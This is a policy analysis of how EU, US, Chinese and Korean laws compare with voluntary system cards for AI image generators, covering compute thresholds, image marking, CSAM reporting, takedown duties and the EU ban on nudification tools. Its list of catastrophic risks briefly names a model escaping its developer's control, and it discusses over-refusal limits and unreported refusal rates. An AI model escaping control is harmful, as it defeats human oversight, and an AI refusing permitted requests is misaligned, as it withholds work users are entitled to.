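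| Publish and report | California SB 53, Business and Professions Code § 22757.10 onward | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| Publish and report | New York RAISE Act, General Business Law article 44-B | Much the same companies as SB 53 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
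| Report | EU AI Act, Articles 53(1)(a) and 55: technical documentation, risk assessment | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties for the largest | 2 August 2025 | €15 million or 3% |
| Report | US Code, title 18, § 2258A: CSAM | Online services that learn of apparent CSAM | In force; fines raised in 2024 | $1 million for a repeated failure |
| Mark | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of generative AI systems | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | €15 million or 3% |
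| Mark | California SB 942, Business and Professions Code § 22757 onward | Generators with more than a million monthly users | 2 August 2026 | $5,000 per violation per day |
| Mark | China's labelling measures, Articles 4–6 | Generators and platforms | 1 September 2025 | Set by other Chinese laws |
| Mark | South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 31 | AI businesses | 22 January 2026 | 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year |
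| Remove | US TAKE IT DOWN Act, section 3 | Platforms for users' content | 19 May 2026 | More than $50,000 per violation |
| Not supply | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb) | Providers and professional users | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |

The maximum EU fine is normally the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of the company's worldwide annual turnover, but for small companies it is the lower of the two. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge US state AI laws, but the order can't repeal them.

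### Which image generators count as general-purpose models

Most of the EU's documentation duties apply only to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists text-to-image generation among the abilities that qualify a model as general-purpose. The model must also have been trained using more than 10²³ floating point operations (single calculations). A model trained using more than 10²⁵ may count as presenting systemic risk, which brings further duties, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

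Developers rarely publish the number of operations used to train a model, but outsiders can estimate it. A common rule of thumb is C ≈ 6 × N × T × D, where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pieces the model divides each image into, and D is the number of images it processes in training, counting repeats. Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6 has 20 billion parameters. If it divides each image into 4,096 pieces, which is typical for a picture of about a million pixels, it uses about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations each time it trains on an image.

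| Threshold | Consequence | Images a model of this size must process |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU duties for general-purpose models | About 200 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU duties for systemic risk | About 20 billion |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | About 200 billion |

Microsoft trained the previous version on more than a billion images, so a model like this probably passes the first threshold. This is less certain if much of the training used small pictures, which take far fewer operations. The model would reach the second threshold only if it trained on a billion full-size images about 20 times each.

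If an image generator is part of the same network as a chatbot's language model, the computing power spent on text counts too. This was the case for OpenAI's GPT-4o generator, and the total could exceed the 10²⁵ threshold. If Images 2.5 is built the same way, OpenAI has many more duties than if it is a separate image model. OpenAI hasn't published the computing figure that would settle this.

### Training data and technical documentation

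Microsoft seems to accept that the duty to publish a training-data summary covers image generators. Its summary for MAI-Image-2.5 follows the official EU form, names Microsoft's Irish subsidiary as the developer and lists the EU launch date as "Coming soon".

Microsoft also answers several questions that aren't on the EU form, such as whether the data includes information about groups of consumers and when the company first used it for training. These questions closely match the list in California's AB 2013, so one document apparently serves both laws. AIAL, which graded the summary of an earlier Microsoft model, called such additional fields generally helpful. But developers can answer California's question about cleaning the data very briefly, as Microsoft did by ticking "Yes" and entering "N/A" under other information about data processing.

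More detailed information goes only to authorities. Under Article 53(1)(a), a developer must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This documentation includes the model's design, its training and how the developer selected its data. The developer must add safety evaluation results and a description of adversarial testing only if the model presents systemic risk. A separate image model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations could therefore comply without documenting any safety evaluation results.

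### The code of practice

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts delivered in July 2025. The European Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Black Forest Labs and Bria AI. Meta, Midjourney, Stability AI and Adobe are not on it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

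When companies sign the code, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow it. This makes enforcement more predictable for them. However, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, notes that such codes don't give a "presumption of conformity". A signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can still find that it broke the law.

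Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its existing safety and transparency work fits the code. This sensibly avoids duplicate work. It also means that part of a system card may now serve a legal purpose, but readers can't tell which part OpenAI would have to keep.

### Why frontier-safety laws can miss sexual images

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring a system card. A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a transparency report by the day of release, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions on its use. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also publish a framework explaining how it handles such risks.

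The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The model must be able to contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few dangers, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

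Sexual deepfakes don't meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, however many there are. Grok's millions of sexualised images came from many separate acts against many people, and none involved a weapon or a loss of control. A company could omit them all from its SB 53 report and still comply. The law also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, but other laws would cover a false claim about nudity filters.

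Few image generators are large enough to reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. By the estimate above, a 20-billion-parameter image model would need to process about 200 billion pictures to reach that threshold. The law is therefore likely to cover an image generator only when the generator is part of a very large language model.

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same gap as California's SB 53. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with the legislature on amendments that made it similar to SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, but in both states the incidents concern catastrophic harm.

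The EU's systemic-risk rules could cover mass production of fake nudes, because the European Commission counts risks to fundamental rights among systemic risks. But the code of practice requires every developer of a model covered by these rules to assess only four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must identify any others themselves, so two companies with similar image generators could disagree about whether to assess sexual deepfakes.

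The focus is narrow because legislators wrote the frontier laws for disasters that no existing law dealt with, whereas criminal, child-protection and privacy laws already dealt with sexual abuse. A disclosure law that listed every harm would also cost more to follow. The drawback is that these other laws mostly punish abusers or require services to react, and the public doesn't learn from them how well a generator's safeguards work.

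### Reporting child abuse material

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. A sexually explicit AI-generated picture counts as child pornography under federal law if it is indistinguishable from a photograph of a real child, or if it was made by altering a picture of an identifiable child. Under a 2024 amendment, a service with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first knowing failure to report and up to $1 million for each later one.

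A company's duty to report abuse begins only once it knows about it. Section 2258A states that a service doesn't have to monitor its users or search for abuse, so a company that searches less may have less to report. The section also lets the company decide most of what goes in a report, which helps explain why Amazon's reports could be useless to investigators.

The law doesn't require companies to publish anything about their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC publishes totals by company, but a developer doesn't have to count images its system generated separately from user uploads and blocked requests.

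### Marking images

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the AI Act has required providers to mark AI-made images in a form that software can read. Systems on the market before that date, including ChatGPT Images 2.0, which launched in April, had until 2 December to comply. Images 2.5 launched in September and had to comply immediately. OpenAI was already adding C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks by then.

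A separate code of practice for marking has 190 signatories, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The European Commission names OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Black Forest Labs among the developers that signed. Signing is voluntary, as it is with the code for general-purpose models, but the law requires marking.

California's SB 942 requires companies to provide a free tool that anyone can use to check whether a picture came from the company's own generator. The EU article doesn't explicitly require such a tool. Under the California law, the hidden mark must carry the provider's name, the system and its version, the time and a unique identifier. California postponed the law's start from January to August 2026. From 1 January 2027, sites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer ones that don't add the mark.

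China requires AI-generated pictures to carry a visible label and a metadata mark that identifies the provider. A provider can supply a picture without the visible label if the user asks, but it must first make the user responsible for labelling the picture, and it must keep a record for at least six months. Platforms must check uploads for marks, and must label pictures that appear to be AI-made. South Korea requires providers to label generated content, and to make the label clear when the picture could pass for real.

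A developer can comply fully with all these marking rules while its filters fail every time.

### Removing images

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Congress passed in 2025, requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces both requirements. The act separately makes it a crime to publish such an image, including an AI-generated one, or to threaten to do so.

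Someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it private doesn't commit this crime, and neither does the company whose generator made it. The removal duty applies to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, as X does, or that regularly publish such images. ChatGPT's image generator probably isn't a forum of this kind, because it returns each picture to the person who asked for it.

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the law in Europe. The United Kingdom now also requires removal within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. The researchers searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material, and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to such material. Manipulated sexual pictures of only eight of the 50, all women, were online, and 22 members appeared on pages that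 put a nudification tool next to their biography or portrait.

The pages with tools are a good reason not to rely on removal, because they may hold no image that a platform could take down but still let visitors make one. Shultz and colleagues also point out that removal depends on victims finding and reporting the pictures, and that most of the harm is on small sites, often outside the EU, that escape its strictest rules.

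Since February 2026, it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence covers people who prompt an AI image generator to make such an image. In January, the UK government also said it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to ban nudification tools. It chose the same bill for its plan to let authorised testers check models for CSAM.

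### The EU's ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, amendments to EU law have prohibited supplying an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. They also prohibit supplying one that makes child sexual abuse material. The ban applies directly to the companies that make image generators.

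A system breaks the ban if it is intended to produce the forbidden images. A general image generator can also break it, but only if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A single successful jailbreak is therefore unlikely to be enough, but one that keeps working while the company ignores it might be.

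According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, "adequate" safeguards should match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the material. To defend itself, a company will need evidence, most obviously a failure rate for sexual images of real people. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft don't publish this rate. The ban gives them a strong reason to measure it but doesn't require them to show it to anyone except the authorities.

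The ban covers exposed genitals, buttocks and female breasts, but not partial nudity that reveals none of these. It therefore doesn't cover edits that put a stranger in an ordinary bikini, although requests of this kind were a large part of the Grok scandal. It also allows improving the brightness of an existing sexual picture, even if the person in it never agreed to the picture, as long as the edit doesn't expose more of them or change the sexual activity shown.

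These limits protect virtual try-on, medical pictures and drawings that don't look real. They refer to exposed body parts, which are much easier to define than sexualised pictures in general. If the law covered any sexualised picture, a filter would have to identify degrading swimsuit photographs, and whether one is degrading depends on the context and on what the person wants. Developers who want to prevent the Grok edits still need policies of their own.

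The ban's effect on private users is less clear. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, writes that private individuals may no longer use AI to make intimate pictures of others without consent. But the ban on use applies to "deployers", and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the act exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph may therefore not be breaking the AI Act, though they may be breaking criminal law.

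The act doesn't apply to tests that a developer runs before putting a system on the market, though other EU law still does. For CSAM, a recital lists red teaming among the legitimate uses that a national "without right" defence can cover, but whether a tester can be prosecuted still depends on the country.

### Who enforces the EU rules

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but no fines applied until 2 August 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Commission and national authorities then began enforcement, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The July amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but this makes little difference to image generators because those rules mostly concern uses such as recruitment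 and medical devices.

The European Union also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for two groups of AI systems: those built by the company that made the underlying model, and those built into a very large online platform. ChatGPT's image generator should belong to the first group, and Grok on X belongs to both. A small company that builds an undressing app on somebody else's model answers to a national authority instead.

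The AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, demand access to its system and order the company to keep documents. It can bring in independent experts and auditors. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. A company that answers with incorrect or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Agent Liability EU.

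The office could use these powers to get much better evidence than a system card provides, such as internal failure rates or the filter settings from a particular week. But it is only required to publish its final decisions, including the company's name and any penalty, and it must protect confidential information. If it investigates a generator and finds nothing wrong, the public may never see the test results.

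It is too early to judge how well the ban works. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced a complaint tool and draft guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they do to stop such apps from spreading. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. That count was made within a day of the ban, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of enforcement.

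Violating the ban carries the highest fines in the act, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, compared with €15 million or 3% for failing to mark images (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limits would be €700 million and €300 million.

### What the law would compel for ChatGPT Images 2.5

The table uses OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 to show how much these laws demand. It covers the main parts of the card and some information the card leaves out. It is based on the likely assumption that the model passes 10²³ operations, and it shows where a duty depends on a higher threshold.

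| Information | Must OpenAI publish it? | Must an authority receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates in nine categories | No | In the EU, if the model presents systemic risk; otherwise the AI Office can ask for what it needs to check the ban |
| Separate rate for sexual images of real people (missing) | No | In the EU, on request |
| Over-refusal and bias (missing) | No | No specific duty in the EU or US |
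| Checks on prompts, uploads and finished images | No | In the EU, on request |
| Biology and cybersecurity tests | A summary in California, if the model passes 10²⁶ operations | In the EU, if the model presents systemic risk |
| Outside red teaming (missing) | In California, how far outsiders took part, above the same threshold | In the EU, if the model presents systemic risk |
| Sources of training data | Yes, as a summary in the EU and California | In the EU, more detail on request |
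| Provenance | The images need marks, and California requires a checking tool | In the EU, on request |
| CSAM found in use | No | Each known case, to NCMEC |

None of these laws requires OpenAI to publish the table of nine failure rates that makes the Images 2.5 card valuable. They mostly require developers to disclose information about training data, which is of little help in judging how the finished product handles a hostile request.

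The severe-risk test results are the part of the card that the law is most likely to require, but the duty depends on how OpenAI built the model. California requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its risk assessment if Images 2.5 is part of a language model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but if it is a separate and much smaller model, OpenAI published those results voluntarily.

Legal requirements cover over-refusal the least, except in China. Companies there must pass a security assessment before offering a generative AI service to the public. TC260-003, the technical document they have followed since 2024, calls for at least 500 questions that the system should answer and allows it to refuse no more than 5% of them. It also requires the system to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. Regulators in China therefore look at both kinds of error, as OpenAI did in 2025.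 But some of the forbidden questions are about political topics that the government censors, and the results go to the authorities, not the public.

### An open-weight model from a small firm

Suppose a European company with 20 employees and a turnover of €10 million releases an image model with 4 billion parameters that anyone can download. By the earlier formula, its training would pass 10²³ operations after processing about a billion full-size pictures. If the company used fewer pictures, the model probably isn't a general-purpose model, in which case the EU's documentation duties don't apply.

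If it used more, the company still has to publish a training-data summary and have a copyright policy. It may not need to prepare the technical documentation, because the act exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk. A licence that forbids commercial use, like the one for FLUX.2 [dev], wouldn't qualify for this exemption. California's AB 2013 requires a training-data summary from companies of any size, but SB 53 doesn't apply. The company would have nothing to report to NCMEC about pictures people make at home, because it never sees them.

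The ban on nudification tools is harder to apply to open models. Alexandersson notes that the usual exemption for open source doesn't cover prohibited systems. Someone who adapts an open model to undress people and offers it as a finished tool may therefore break the ban. But the ban concerns AI systems, and it isn't obvious that a file of model weights is one. A company that also provides an app or a website for the model would have a much weaker argument that the ban doesn't apply.

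Even if the ban applies, the company is responsible only for misuse that requires no "significant technical modification". Retraining the whole model would presumably count as significant. Adding a small, ready-made LoRA file takes a few minutes, so a regulator could argue that it doesn't count. Under the law, which corrections are reasonable also depends partly on how the company releases the model. Shultz and colleagues want the EU rules to explicitly cover the misuse of open-weight models.

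The maximum fine would be €700,000, since small companies face the lower of the two limits. This company would not have to disclose the number of attack prompts, the outside testers or a comparison with other models, all of which Black Forest Labs reported for its FLUX.2 tests. Yet test results before launch matter most for an open-weight release, because the company can't add a filter later.

### Voluntary and binding disclosure compared

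| | Voluntary disclosure | Binding disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the content | The developer | Legislators and regulators, though the developer writes the answers |
| Who receives it | Anyone | The public for summaries; authorities for most technical details |
| Timing | Usually around launch, but the developer decides | Set by law, such as by the day of release under SB 53 |
| Verification | Outsiders who test the product without help | Authorities with access to records, if they decide to look |
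| Penalty for falsehood | Consumer-protection or securities law | Specific fines, as well as those laws |
| Freedom to stop | Complete, unless a contract says otherwise | None while the law applies and the product is on the market |

Binding disclosure is stronger on the last two points. OpenAI stopped publishing over-refusal scores without giving a reason, which it couldn't have done if a law had required them. But lawmakers can delay legal duties. California postponed its marking law by seven months, and the EU gave older systems four more months and pushed back its high-risk rules by well over a year.

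Voluntary disclosure for image generators has so far been better than legally required disclosure in both content and audience. OpenAI's nine failure rates are more informative about abuse than anything the EU or California requires a company to publish. Verification could become the law's greatest advantage, but an authority has to use its powers first, and nobody routinely audits the documents.

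One objection to legal requirements is that they may make safety documents less detailed. A company that has to fill in a form can ask its lawyers for the shortest answer that complies, then treat the form as all it has to do. Under the EU's ban, a published failure rate for fake nudes could also help a regulator show that such pictures are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, which gives the company a reason to publish less even if it measures more.

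Microsoft's EU form has a single sentence about illegal content, which gives some support to the objection that legal duties lead to thinner documents. But Microsoft's voluntary model card from September had no safety figures either, so the law can't be the only cause. OpenAI published a card with its results by category in September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to issue fines. This shows that detailed voluntary reports can exist alongside legal duties, though one card doesn't prove the objection wrong.

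The amount of detail in a disclosure also depends on what the form requires. The EU's form requires only a "general description" of measures against illegal content, and Microsoft supplied one vague sentence. That sentence would not have been enough if the form had required the number of images the company checked against databases of known abuse and the number that matched.
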